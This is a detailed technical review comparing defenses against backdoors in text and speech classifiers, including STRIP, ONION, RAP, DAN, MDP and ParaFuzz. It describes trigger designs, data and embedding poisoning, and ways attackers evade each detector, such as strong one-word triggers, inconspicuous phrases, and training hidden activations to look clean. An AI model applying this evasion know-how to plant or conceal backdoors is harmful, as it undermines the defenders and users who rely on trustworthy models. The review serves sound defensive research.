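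### The headline averages

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues report an average FAR of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at an FRR of 3%. The text figure is the mean of 2.05% for movie reviews and 0.15% for the complaint CNN. Including the complaint LSTM raises it to 1.9%. The audio figure is the result for the waveform model alone, and the average of the two speech models is 4.5%.

The 2022 journal version repeats both figures in its abstract. It raises the number of backdoored models from 28 to "more than 30" and describes the method as "input-agnostic". It also limits the claim of error-free detection on images to attacks with a high success rate.

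The corrected averages are still low, but the spread between models matters more to a defender. The FAR for complaints was more than 20 times as high with one network as with the other, and a customer would not know in advance which rate to expect from their own model.

Text and speech were also clearly harder than images. In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues tested four image models they had trained themselves and missed no triggered images at any threshold, even when they blended in pictures from an unrelated collection, such as traffic signs superimposed on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They concluded that the source of the perturbation hardly matters as long as it is strong. They did not repeat this test with unrelated texts or sounds, although the result would be useful to a defender with few clean inputs of the right kind. The conclusion may not hold for text, because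 the opposite-class step relies on borrowed words that count as evidence for the other class, and words from an unrelated source such as a cookbook would not provide that evidence.

### Short and long triggers

To test whether trigger length matters, Gao and colleagues trained 15 versions of the complaint LSTM, with triggers of 1 to 15 words. They chose new words and positions at random for each version. The FAR fell as the triggers became longer, and they judged it low for the longer triggers at an FRR of 5%.

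They attribute this to the strength of the attack, since longer triggers succeed more often. The success rates support this explanation only for the shortest trigger. The table lists some of these rates alongside the share of copies in which at least one trigger word survives 70% replacement, calculated as 1 − 0.7^m.

| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | At least one word survives |
|---|---|---|
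| 1 | 69.86% | 30% |
| 2 | 98.09% | 51% |
| 5 | 97.91% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.94% | 97% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 99.5% |

Between 2 and 15 words, the success rate rises by less than two percentage points, while the survival rate almost doubles. The higher survival rate is therefore the more likely reason that detection improves beyond two words.

The two explanations have different consequences for an attacker. If detection depended only on the success rate, an attacker could evade it only by accepting a weaker attack. Gao and colleagues argue similarly that evasion defeats the attacker's purpose. If detection depends instead on whether the trigger survives, an attacker should look for a short trigger that works well. The one-word trigger in this test fell far short of the 95% success rate that Gao and colleagues set as their standard, but Yang and colleagues achieved rates above 99% with the single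 word "cf". This experiment did not include a strong one-word trigger, which is the hardest case for word replacement.

For speech, they compared noise triggers of four lengths on the waveform model: 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 milliseconds. They expected longer triggers to succeed more often, but the success rates were 96.45%, 95.27%, 95.91% and 98.36%, so the shortest trigger did better than the two of medium length. The FAR was generally lower for the 300- and 1,000-millisecond triggers, the two most successful, which fits their view that strong attacks are easier to detect. But the triggers differed in position as well as length. The shortest ran from 100 to 400 milliseconds, while those of 500 and 700 milliseconds ran to the end of the recording, where many speakers may already have finished the word. With one model for each length and success rates within about three percentage points of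 each other, the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of position.

It suggests that a short noise trigger is less of a problem for perturbation by mixing than a short text trigger is for word replacement, because the noise always remains in the mixture.

### Several triggers in one model

The other two tests use models that contain more than one backdoor. Gao and colleagues took them from a list of attack variants published with Neural Cleanse, a method that inspects a model before deployment. For each class, Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest change that would make the model assign every input to that class. It flags a class as a possible backdoor target if the change is much smaller than for the rest. An attacker can defeat this comparison by using many triggers, because no class stands out if every class is a target label. STRIP-ViTA examines one input at a time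 without comparing classes, so these variants should be a less severe test for it than for Neural Cleanse.

In the first test, each trigger had its own target label. The speech model had two 500-millisecond triggers. Noise in the first half of the recording made the model output "zero", and noise in the second half made it output "one". At an FRR of 3%, the FAR was 3.65% for the first trigger and 2.45% for the second, about the same as with a single trigger. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

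The complaints classifier had ten triggers, one for each class, with success rates between 96.53% and 100%. The detector kept the FAR below 3% for every trigger, but only at an FRR of 5%. At the strictest thresholds, it missed many inputs containing certain triggers because a few clean complaints had extremely low scores.

In the second test, all the triggers in a model led to the same target label. The complaint model had ten triggers, each with a success rate of at least 99.21%, and the FAR was below 2% for every trigger at an FRR of 3%. The detector did worse on speech, missing 7.95% of the recordings with the second of two triggers at the same FRR. Gao and colleagues discount nearly all of these misses, saying the trigger had not worked on those recordings. If so, this trigger failed on more than 7% of recordings, and the attack was weaker than they had intended.

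The ten-trigger complaint models have a more serious weakness as test cases, which is their low accuracy on clean inputs. It was 64.35% with ten target labels and 64% with one, compared with 78.90% for a model without a backdoor. The cause is probably the amount of poisoned data. With 3,000 poisoned complaints for each trigger, about 30% of the training examples carried a trigger and a label chosen by the attacker. A customer who tested the model on their own held-out complaints would have good reason to reject it without using a detector. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to tune such an attack more carefully, and they leave this to future work.

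The loss of accuracy may also have made detection easier. A model that misclassifies more than a third of clean complaints probably makes less certain predictions on them, which raises the clean scores and therefore the threshold. A better-tuned attack that preserved clean accuracy would remove this advantage.

Gao and colleagues left out one variant on the list, the transparent trigger, which is a faint pattern laid over a picture. They said it does not apply to text or sound. This is reasonable for text, because a word is either present or absent. But the obvious equivalent for sound is a quieter noise, and they did not vary the volume. Volume could well affect the FAR more than length does, because a quiet trigger is easier to drown out than a loud one when the detector adds a second voice at full volume.

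### Small models and conspicuous triggers

Gao and colleagues trained each model for a single task. The text models had about four million parameters, and the speech models had 1.08 million and 0.37 million. The smallest language models that Souly and colleagues later backdoored have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the text models.

Model size matters because the method depends on how a model responds to damaged input. Replacing 70% of a review's words leaves a jumble from two texts, with most of the grammar gone. A small classifier trained only on reviews probably relies on individual words, so a mixture of favourable and unfavourable ones makes it uncertain. A model first trained on large amounts of ordinary text may also respond to word order, which could make it more or less confident on a jumble. The results with an LSTM and a small CNN do not show which.

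The triggers also made detection easier. Any one of the rare or misspelled words was strong evidence of the attack, so the trigger could still work after most of them were replaced. A human reader would also notice "comoany" and "xxxxxthrough" in the same complaint, and a spelling checker might flag them. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would use an ordinary phrase, or common words that are rare only in combination. The model would then have to rely on several words together, so replacing words would break the trigger more often.

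The fixed positions are also awkward for the attacker. To use the complaint trigger as designed, someone would have to write a complaint with "researcher" as the 5th word, "optimistic" as the 147th, and eight more words at set positions between them. An attacker is more likely to use a trigger that works anywhere in the text. The analysis of word replacement gives no reason to expect such a trigger to be easier or harder to detect, but these experiments did not test one.

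The noise trigger had similar advantages. In the main test it lasted for the whole recording, and Gao and colleagues added it to a large share of the training data. They poisoned 1,000 recordings, which is almost 9% of the training set if they trained on 11,360 recordings, as they state in one place. Elsewhere they describe all 20,827 recordings as training examples. If an attacker could slip only a few recordings into a public collection, the model might learn the backdoor less thoroughly.

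All the attacks on text and speech used input-agnostic triggers. Gao and colleagues call detecting triggers that work only on certain classes an open challenge. They had already shown what happens when an attacker trains an image model to evade the detector, but the 2019 experiments on text and speech include no such attacker.

The experiments also lacked a competing method to measure against, since none of the four other detectors listed for comparison had published results on text or speech. They show that random word replacement can detect a conspicuous trigger in a small classifier, but not how well it compares with other ways of perturbing text. Software developers have nevertheless adopted STRIP as a general method. The BackdoorMBTI toolkit's documentation, *Defenses*, lists it for audio, images and text, but cites only the original paper on images.

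## Comparisons on text with inserted trigger words and sentences

After 2019, research on text backdoors moved to BERT, a language model from Google that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before a developer trains it for a specific task. Most of these tests use a version with 110 million parameters, more than 25 times as many as the text models in the first STRIP experiments. The attacks also became less conspicuous, with the attacker typically inserting one rare word or one ordinary sentence per text instead of seven or ten odd words. STRIP did much worse under these conditions, and two detectors designed for text, ONION and RAP, became the main alternatives to it.

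### ONION: removing words that do not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that an inserted trigger usually interrupts the text around it. They measure the interruption with a second language model, GPT-2, which estimates how likely each word is after the words before it. For a text of n words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}))

where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the i-th word. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The more natural the text, the lower the perplexity.

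1. Compute the perplexity p_0 of the whole text.
2. Delete one word at a time and compute the perplexity p_i of what remains.
3. Give each word the suspicion score f_i = p_0 − p_i.
4. Remove every word whose score is above a threshold and send the remaining text to the classifier.

The defender uses clean texts to set the threshold as low as possible without losing much accuracy. Unlike STRIP, ONION repairs a text instead of rejecting it. It also doesn't measure how the deletions change the suspect model's output, so it detects odd writing rather than the backdoor itself.

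In Qi and colleagues' examples, the trigger "tq" has a suspicion score of 211 and "mn" has 149. The trigger "mb" scores 86.88, slightly below the 86.90 of the harmless word "soccer" in a sentence about a film, so any single threshold that removes that "mb" would also remove "soccer".

On SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, ONION reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger against BERT from 100% to about 40%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Of 912 triggered sentences, ONION left the trigger in 222, and the attack succeeded on all of them. It removed the trigger from the other 690, but the model still gave 18% of these the target label. Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes, since the model also misclassified about 9% of clean sentences. In other cases, ONION had probably removed words that expressed the reviewer's opinion. The share given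 the target label rose from 15% when ONION removed only the trigger to 33% when it also removed four or more other words.

An inserted sentence was much harder to remove, and the attack still succeeded about 76% of the time. If the trigger is "I watched this 3D movie", deleting any one word leaves a sentence no more natural than before, so no word stands out. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that ONION works poorly against sentences written to fit their context and triggers based on grammatical structure.

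### RAP: a word that lowers confidence by a set amount

RAP ("robustness-aware perturbation") keeps the whole text and adds one word at the front. Yang and colleagues argue that backdoor training makes the trigger robust. If so, the extra word should hardly affect the model's prediction for a triggered text. The word must still affect clean texts, which an ordinary word would usually barely do, but a very disruptive word might change the predictions for triggered texts too. They found it hard, and sometimes impossible, to find an existing word that lowered the model's confidence on all clean texts by a controlled amount, so they made one.

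They did this by changing a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a label to protect, ideally the one an attacker is most likely to want, such as "not spam" in a spam filter.
2. Choose a rare word and insert it at the start of clean texts that have this label.
3. Adjust only the embedding of that word until inserting it lowers the probability of the protected label by an amount between two bounds.
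4. Record the drop for each clean text and choose a threshold that gives the desired false rejection rate (FRR).
5. When the model later assigns the protected label to an input, insert the word and run the model again. Flag the input if the probability drops by less than the threshold.

The word goes at the front because BERT cuts off the end of a long text. Let p(x) be the probability of the protected label for text x, and let t̂ be the inserted word. The drop is

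d(x) = p(x) − p(x + t̂)

and the defender adjusts the embedding to minimise the loss

L = E[λ max(0, c_low − d(x)) + max(0, d(x) − c_up)]

where E is the average over clean texts with the protected label. In the main tests, the lower bound c_low was 0.1, the upper bound c_up was 0.3 and λ was 1. A drop of 0.04 is too small and adds 0.06 to the loss. A drop of 0.45 is too large and adds 0.15, while a drop of 0.2 adds nothing. The upper bound keeps the word from becoming so disruptive that it also affects triggered texts.

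The defender has no triggered texts to include in the loss, so step 3 guarantees only that perturbing clean texts changes the model's output. Whether the output stays stable when triggered texts are perturbed depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

### When a suitable word exists

For a task with two classes, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a perturbation can separate clean from triggered texts. It has two main assumptions. The first is that the model classifies clean texts correctly by some margin, giving the target label a probability of at least σ₁ > ½ when that label is correct and at most σ₂ < ½ when it is not. The second is that the trigger works on every input the model would otherwise place in the other class, even after a small change to that input.

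These assumptions limit how sensitive a triggered text can be. If a tiny change could lower its probability steeply, a slightly larger change would push it below ½, and the trigger would have failed on an input where it is supposed to work. The theorem states that a suitable perturbation exists if, for some drop δ,

2a σ(δ) / b < δ

The size of the smallest perturbation that lowers the probability of every clean target-class text by at least δ is σ(δ). The number a is the highest probability that any triggered text reaches, minus ¼. The number b is a distance by which the defender can alter any clean text of the other class without changing its label. When the inequality holds, the perturbation lowers the probability of every clean target-class text by at least δ and that of every triggered text by less, so a threshold of δ makes no errors.

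The defender needs a small change that has a large effect on clean texts. Yang and colleagues consider this realistic because earlier research found "universal" perturbations, small changes that make a model misclassify nearly any input.

The condition is stricter than it looks, though. In the theorem, b = (½ − σ₂)/(2G), where G is the steepest slope of the probability at any clean text of the other class. With a strong trigger, a is close to ¾, so the inequality requires δ/σ(δ) to be at least about 6G. This means the chosen perturbation must affect every clean target-class text about six times as steeply as any perturbation affects a clean text of the other class, at least initially. The proof also treats the perturbation as a small shift of the input, while RAP inserts a whole word and shifts all the others by one place. RAP may still work when the theorem does not apply, but the evidence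 for that has to come from experiments.

### The 2021 comparison

Yang and colleagues compared STRIP, ONION and RAP on BERT, using three datasets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and two of abusive messages (Twitter and Jigsaw). The protected label, which was also the attacker's target, was "positive" for reviews and "inoffensive" for messages. They tested three attacks, inserting a single trigger into each text. The first attack used a rare word such as "mb", and the second used a sentence of up to 14 words. The third, embedding poisoning, also used a rare word, but the attacker changed only that word's embedding in the model. RAP's technique comes from this attack. All three attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

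The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) with thresholds set for a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1% on the calibration samples. On the test texts, the FRR was between 0.7% and 1.6%. The last column gives the share of words that STRIP replaced. For ONION, a triggered text counts as detected if it loses the target label after suspicious words are removed.

| Dataset and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP | STRIP's replacement ratio |
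|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentence | 27.78% | 99.23% | 1.35% | 5% |
| IMDB, rare word | 3.88% | 7.72% | 0.20% | 40% |
| IMDB, embedding poisoning | 1.12% | 6.58% | 0.52% | 40% |
| Yelp, sentence | 31.02% | 99.53% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Yelp, rare word | 31.38% | 3.46% | 0.00% | 60% |
| Yelp, embedding poisoning | 48.01% | 3.62% | 0.02% | 60% |
| Amazon, sentence | 1.37% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 5% |
| Amazon, rare word | 5.08% | 4.76% | 0.01% | 5% |
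| Amazon, embedding poisoning | 23.04% | 5.36% | 0.07% | 30% |
| Twitter, sentence | 29.85% | 93.58% | 0.03% | 5% |
| Twitter, rare word | 10.75% | 52.20% | 0.00% | 5% |
| Twitter, embedding poisoning | 87.89% | 55.90% | 0.18% | 5% |
| Jigsaw, sentence | 82.81% | 98.68% | 0.08% | 60% |
| Jigsaw, rare word | 72.84% | 27.66% | 0.00% | 70% |
| Jigsaw, embedding poisoning | 68.82% | 27.23% | 9.67% | 70% |

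RAP had the lowest FAR in all 15 cases. Its average was 0.8%, compared with 35% for STRIP and 46% for ONION.

ONION was useless against trigger sentences. On four of the five datasets it missed about 99% of triggered texts, as would a detector that flagged 1% of texts at random. Against rare trigger words, it worked well on reviews but much less well on abusive messages. Swear words are also rare and unexpected, so ONION removes them along with the trigger, and the remaining text looks inoffensive, as the attacker wanted.

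A more aggressive threshold can make ONION worse for the same reason. On Yelp, its FAR for the rare-word trigger rose from 3.46% at an FRR of 1% to 11.56% at an FRR of 5%, probably because it removed words that revealed the reviewer's opinion.

STRIP often missed single-word triggers because replacing many of the words in a text usually removes the trigger. On Yelp, it missed 31.38% of the reviews containing a rare trigger word, even at the replacement ratio that worked best against this attack.

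RAP's one weak result was 9.67% for embedding poisoning on Jigsaw. The argument that the trigger is robust depends on the attacker training the whole model to respond to it. An attacker who changes only one embedding is much less able to make the trigger robust. But RAP missed almost nothing against the same attack on Yelp, so this limitation does not always matter.

The FRR in this comparison covers only clean texts that the model assigns to the protected label. If half of all clean texts receive that label, an FRR of 1% means that RAP rejects about 0.5% of clean texts overall.

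### From replacing 70% of words to replacing 5%

Gao and colleagues replaced 70% of the words. Yang and colleagues tried ratios from 5% to 90%, and 5% worked best in seven of the 15 cases, including four of the five with a trigger sentence. A 14-word sentence stays whole in about half of the copies when 5% of the words are replaced, but in fewer than one in a thousand at 40%.

In a re-test the following year, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, used a ratio of 5% throughout, except for 40% against the trigger sentence on IMDB. They say they followed the earlier recommendation, but they appear to have reversed it, since 40% had been the best ratio for the rare word, not the sentence. STRIP did worse against both triggers in the re-test. At an FRR of 5%, its FAR rose from 18.26% in 2021 to 45.00% for the sentence, and from 0.22% to 10.82% for the rare word. The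 reversed ratios may explain much of the increase, although each group also trained its own backdoored models.

Replacing 5% of the words is hardly a strong perturbation. It changes 11 or 12 words in an average IMDB review of 230 words. The average Twitter message in these tests has 17 words and the average SST-2 sentence has 19, so 5% of either is less than one word, and the program may replace one word or none depending on how it rounds. If it replaces none, all the copies are identical to the input, and the entropy score is just the uncertainty of the model's original prediction.

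Such a detector can still catch triggered texts if the backdoor makes the model unusually certain. But it then measures confidence rather than testing whether a prediction survives damage to the input, which was the idea behind STRIP. Neither study compares the detector with one that uses the entropy of the model's prediction on the unaltered text, so neither shows whether the small perturbation adds anything.

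### The 2022 re-test

Chen and colleagues used six attacks and a more lenient FRR of 5%. Two of the researchers had also worked on RAP, so the check was not fully independent. The team was also introducing a competing method, DAN, which compares the model's internal activations for an input with those for clean texts, without perturbing the input. It flags inputs whose activations are far from the clean ones in any layer.

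The table gives the average FAR over the attacks tested in each setting. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later models similar to BERT. In the two fine-tuning rows, the user trained the backdoored model further on clean SST-2 sentences before using it.

| Setting | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 77.40% | 39.53% | 9.31% | 0.51% |
| BERT, IMDB | 27.20% | 25.09% | 13.62% | 3.12% |
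| BERT, Twitter | 36.52% | 67.69% | 18.58% | 9.47% |
| BERT, backdoor from IMDB, then fine-tuning | 63.56% | 43.66% | 21.56% | 0.01% |
| BERT, backdoor from Yelp, then fine-tuning | 76.91% | 45.22%* | 79.06% | 0.00% |
| RoBERTa | 43.01% | 52.71% | 23.49% | 1.13% |
| DeBERTa | 89.79% | 36.37% | 25.45% | 9.84% |

*Recalculated from the five individual results; the published average is 56.53%.

When the trigger was a single rare word in SST-2, STRIP missed 97.99% of triggered sentences, while random flagging would have missed 95%. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to the trigger being replaced as often as any other word. That can't be the main reason here, because replacing 5% of the words rarely removes the trigger. More likely, the clean sentences were also nearly intact, and the model classified them as confidently as the triggered ones.

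ONION missed 17.43% of the SST-2 sentences with one trigger word, but 41% to 46% of the sentences in two attacks that inserted two trigger words. When ONION deletes one of the two words, the other still makes the sentence look odd, so the perplexity falls less.

RAP again did well when the attacker had trained the whole model with a single rare word as the trigger, missing 0.15% of these texts on IMDB and 0.07% on Twitter. Against embedding poisoning, at the same FRR of 5%, its FAR rose from 0.46% in 2021 to 18.75% in 2022 on IMDB, and from 0.09% to 42.69% on Twitter. The model, datasets and attack were nominally the same, so RAP's success against this attack must depend on details such as the choice of trigger word or chance differences in training. RAP also missed 43.60% of SST-2 texts with a trigger sentence, and 93.52% when the model was RoBERTa.

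Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to a weakened backdoor. When the attacker has changed only an embedding, or the user has fine-tuned the model, the trigger still works but is less robust, so the extra word lowers the model's confidence on triggered texts too. Fine-tuning caused fewer misses in the 2021 tests. Yang and colleagues had lowered the bounds to 0.05 and 0.2 for fine-tuned models, and RAP missed at most 8.86% of triggered texts at an FRR of 1%. In the re-test, it missed 79.06% on average when the attacker had used Yelp.

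The attacks in those Yelp tests succeeded on every triggered text. A backdoor can therefore work perfectly on unaltered inputs and still fail when the defender adds a single word. This undermines the rule proposed by Gao and colleagues that stronger attacks are easier to detect. RAP relies on the backdoor still working after the word is added, which the success rate does not measure.

An attacker can also remove the difference in robustness with little reduction in attack success. Chen and colleagues trained backdoored models so that the internal activations for triggered texts resembled those for clean ones. They designed this attack to evade DAN, but DAN still caught about 90% or more of the triggered texts. RAP missed nearly 99% of them when the trigger was a rare word or a sentence, and the attacks still succeeded at least 99.67% of the time.

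### What RAP requires of the defender

Many classifiers, unlike a spam filter, have no obvious label to protect. In the complaint task from the first experiments, an attacker might want to target any of the ten classes. Yang and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure for every label. The complaint task would then need ten specially made words, each with its own threshold and enough clean texts to set it. At run time, the defender would insert only the word for the predicted label, so each input would still need just two predictions.

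RAP also needs the model's output probabilities, since a fall from 0.97 to 0.80 is invisible to a defender with hard-label access.

The most restrictive requirement is write access to an embedding. To adjust the embedding, the defender also has to calculate how each of its numbers affects the output, which normally requires a copy of the whole model. A company that has downloaded BERT can do this, unlike a customer of an online prediction service.

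A company with the whole model can also read its internal activations, so it could use DAN, which outperformed RAP in most of the 2022 tests and needs neither a protected label to train against nor a special word. RAP is therefore practical mainly for someone who has the model but wants a simpler signal than its activations. STRIP needs only the model's probabilities, while ONION needs nothing from the suspect model but requires the defender to run a second language model.

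### Re-tests from 2024 to 2026

Later comparisons have been less favourable to all three methods. *BadActs* (2024) tested them on BERT with four datasets and two kinds of inserted trigger, rare words and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". STRIP's AUROC was between 51% and 54% in all eight cases, hardly better than guessing. RAP's ranged from 41% on hate-speech detection to 90% on Yelp reviews, both with rare-word triggers. *BadActs*' own detector, which counts abnormal internal activations, scored between 92% and nearly 100%.

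RAP's low scores may partly result from how it was evaluated. A clean negative review already has a near-zero probability of "positive", so inserting the special word barely lowers it, just as with a triggered text. RAP avoids this problem by checking only inputs that the model assigns the protected label. If a comparison included equal numbers of clean texts from both classes, even a perfect RAP would have an AUROC of only about 75%. Five of the eight results lie between 69% and 78%, which fits this explanation, but the 41% result must have another cause.

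In the same tests, ONION again worked better against rare-word attacks than against sentence attacks. After it removed suspicious words, rare-word attacks still succeeded 10% to 48% of the time, and sentence attacks 76% to 99% of the time.

*Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) introduced a backdoor that an attacker can install in BERT without retraining it, and RAP missed more than two thirds of the triggered texts at an FRR of 1%. The survey *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) still lists ONION and the text version of STRIP as defences. But ONION can wrongly flag many legitimate inputs outside the tasks it was built for. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a question-answering dataset, ONION caught every sample with a trigger word but also flagged 58.7% of the clean ones.

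The most recent comparison uses larger models and gives the defender less access. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) planted backdoors in two seven-billion-parameter chat models used as classifiers. The triggers included inserted words, inserted sentences and words with poisoned embeddings. The defender could not see the weights or probabilities, so RAP and STRIP would not work in their original form, and the comparison omits both. It includes ONION because that method needs only the text.

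Liu and Zou leave the input unperturbed and ask the model for a label and a short explanation, then check how many of the explanation's words occur in the input. If a trigger makes the model label an angry review positive, the explanation may include praise that isn't in the review. With thresholds set for an FRR of 5%, this check outperformed ONION and every other detector they tested, on both models and all five datasets. An attacker can weaken the check by training the model to give plausible explanations along with the false labels. Liu and Zou added further checks against such attackers, which helped but did not solve the problem.

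## Text experiments with masking, paraphrase and triggers made of grammar or style

Swapping, deleting or inserting a few words detects backdoors best when the trigger is also a few words. But a trigger can also be a sentence structure or writing style, which isn't contained in any single word. Researchers have therefore tried masking words, paraphrasing the whole text, reversing its meaning, and altering the model instead of the text. Several of these methods also outperform STRIP and RAP on ordinary inserted triggers.

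### Masking words

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi et al., 2023) presents masking-differential prompting (MDP), a defense for people who adapt a downloaded language model with very few labelled examples, typically 16 per class. These users classify text by having the model fill in a blank. For a film review, they might add "the movie is ___" and choose the class from the probabilities of words such as "great" and "terrible".

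MDP uses the labelled examples as reference points, called anchors.

1. Run the model on each labelled example and store the probability of every vocabulary word that could fill the blank.
2. Do the same for a new input and measure its distance from each anchor.
3. Hide randomly chosen words of the input behind a mask symbol and measure the distances again.
4. Compare the order of the anchors, from nearest to farthest, before and after masking.
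5. Repeat with other words masked, and flag the input if the results of step 4 vary by more than a threshold.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If k(v) is the probability of word v for the input and a_i(v) its probability for the i-th anchor, the distance is

d_i(x) = Σ k(v) ln(k(v) / a_i(v))

Let x̂ be the masked input. Its sensitivity to that mask is

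τ(x) = Kendall(d(x̂), d(x))

Kendall's coefficient compares two rankings. If C pairs of anchors keep their order and D pairs swap, it equals (C − D)/(C + D), so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

Suppose a negative review contains a one-word trigger for "positive", and there are 16 positive and 16 negative anchors. The review starts out closer to every positive anchor than to any negative one. Masking a harmless word barely changes the order of the anchors, so τ stays near 1. Masking the trigger makes the review closer to every negative anchor than to any positive one. If the order within each class is unchanged, 256 of the 496 pairs swap and τ falls to about −0.03. τ therefore depends heavily on which word the defender masks, while for a clean review it should stay fairly constant.

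Xi and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma. They analyse a simplified case with one anchor, a one-word trigger and one masked word at a time in a text of n words. Let κ⁺ be the lowest probability of the target label when the trigger is intact, and κ⁻ the highest when it is masked. With h(p) as the distance of a prediction p from the anchor and γ as the threshold, the attacker escapes detection only if

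|h(κ⁺) − h(κ⁻)| ≤ γn/√(n − 1)

An attacker needs a large gap between κ⁺ and κ⁻ for a strong attack but a small one to evade detection. The bound loosens as texts get longer, because the variation the detector measures is the gap multiplied by √(n − 1)/n, which is 24% of the gap for a 16-word sentence and under 7% for a 230-word review. A defender could compensate by masking a fixed share of the words. The argument also doesn't cover triggers that still work when any one of their words is missing.

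### Results with few examples

Xi and colleagues tested five attacks on five collections of sentences, which averaged 10 to 24 words. All detectors had the same 16 examples per class, and the researchers used those examples to set thresholds for a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5%. Averaged over the 25 pairings of attack and collection, the false acceptance rate (FAR) was 5% for MDP, 27% for ONION, 49% for RAP and 81% for STRIP. The researchers write that MDP had the lowest FAR in every case, but their table shows ONION lower in three. Having so few examples also handicapped the older detectors, because RAP had little data to shape its special word and STRIP had few texts to borrow from.

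The attack by Yang and colleagues works only when several trigger words appear together. STRIP's word replacement usually breaks such a trigger, and STRIP missed 77% of these inputs on average, while MDP missed only 2.5%. The requirement makes the attack easier for MDP to detect, since masking any one of the words switches the backdoor off.

To keep its FAR low, MDP needs anchors and a tuned prompt as well as the class probabilities. When Xi and colleagues dropped the anchors and measured only how much the probability of the predicted class varied, the average FAR rose from 5% to 55%. The main results also used a prompt that the defender had tuned numerically, partly to make clean inputs less sensitive to masking. With prompts made of ordinary words, the FAR was between 11% and 38% on four of the five collections.

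### Why masking and STRIP look for opposite signs

STRIP tests for over-robustness and MDP tests for fragility, and a triggered input can show both. STRIP adds words from other texts, which can be evidence for another class, whereas masking only hides words and adds no contrary evidence. A clean text with one or two words hidden still means roughly the same, so a large change after masking suggests that a hidden word mattered far more than the rest.

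The scores also differ, but both can flag an input from the same set of copies. Suppose each word of a 20-word review with a one-word trigger is masked in turn, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 99% on the 19 copies with the trigger and 5% on the copy without it. The average entropy is 0.09 bits, because the model is confident every time. A clean review that gets 85% on every copy scores 0.61 bits, so STRIP's rule would flag the triggered one. The standard deviation of the probabilities is 0.20 for the triggered review and zero for the clean one, so a rule based on variation would flag it too.

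### Rewriting the text

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ParaFuzz*, rewrite the entire input. They assume that a trigger adds nothing to the meaning of a text. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning and loses the trigger, a clean text should keep its label and a triggered one should return to its true label. With F as the classifier and G as the paraphraser, the detector flags x whenever

F(x) ≠ F(G(x))

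At run time, this method takes two predictions and works with hard-label access. The paraphraser was ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time. When simply asked to paraphrase, it replaced a few words with synonyms and left several triggers in place, including the inserted word "likelihood", a biblical style and a sentence structure.

They therefore use fuzzing to search for a better instruction. Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that randomly mutates inputs and keeps the mutants that reveal something new. Every instruction begins "Paraphrase these sentences and make them", and the search varies the ending.

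1. Use trigger inversion to reconstruct a stand-in for the trigger, and add it to clean texts to make triggered examples.
2. Score each instruction by how well it separates these examples from clean ones.
3. Take the best instruction and have ChatGPT produce variants that keep its keywords, copy its structure or recombine it with others.
4. Keep a variant if it scores higher, or if it exposes a triggered example that no earlier instruction did.
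5. Stop when the score is high enough or time runs out.

The second condition in step 4 stops the search from settling on an instruction that handles only easy cases. One instruction that worked against the biblical style ended with "gossiping like a school girl". It replaced archaic words and long constructions with plain modern ones.

Yan and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged inputs that are triggered, and recall, the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, which equals one minus the FAR. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first row of the table gives averages across 24 backdoored review classifiers from the TrojAI competition, whose triggers were inserted characters, words or phrases.

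| Attack and dataset | ParaFuzz | ONION | STRIP | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted triggers, 24 TrojAI models | 90.6% | 83.6% | 37.3% | 11.9% |
| Embedding poisoning, IMDB | 93.4% | 94.2% | 60.8% | 18.9% |
| Style, SST-2 | 89.6% | 57.7% | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| Sentence structure, AG News | 77.6% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

ParaFuzz outperforms ONION modestly on inserted triggers and by a large margin on triggers made of style or sentence structure. It still missed about a third of the inputs with sentence-structure triggers (66% recall). On one TrojAI model, whose trigger was the phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience", ChatGPT treated the phrase as part of the message and wrote that the book was "mostly for fixing your conscience".

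It is unclear how much the search contributes. For the TrojAI models, Yan and colleagues used the ending "sound like a young girl", which they describe as a random starting prompt. They tested the search itself on one model, where three different starting points all led to F1 scores above 90%. But they gave it 50 examples with the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. In practice, a company that can send every review to a chatbot for rewriting could instead ask it whether each review is positive, and would then hardly need the suspect classifier.

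### Reversing the meaning, or altering the model

Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, had earlier proposed reversing a review's sentiment rather than paraphrasing it, because they found that random words hardly changed the sentiment of clean reviews. One technique replaces adjectives, turning "a lousy movie" into "a perfect movie", and another puts a favourable adjective in front of a noun. The label should then change for a clean review but not for a triggered one. They measure the Euclidean distance between the predictions before and after the change, and flag inputs whose predictions move too little. In a preliminary test, the distances separated clean from triggered reviews fairly well when the triggers were inserted words or sentences. The researchers reported no error rates and did not test the subtler triggers they had invented.

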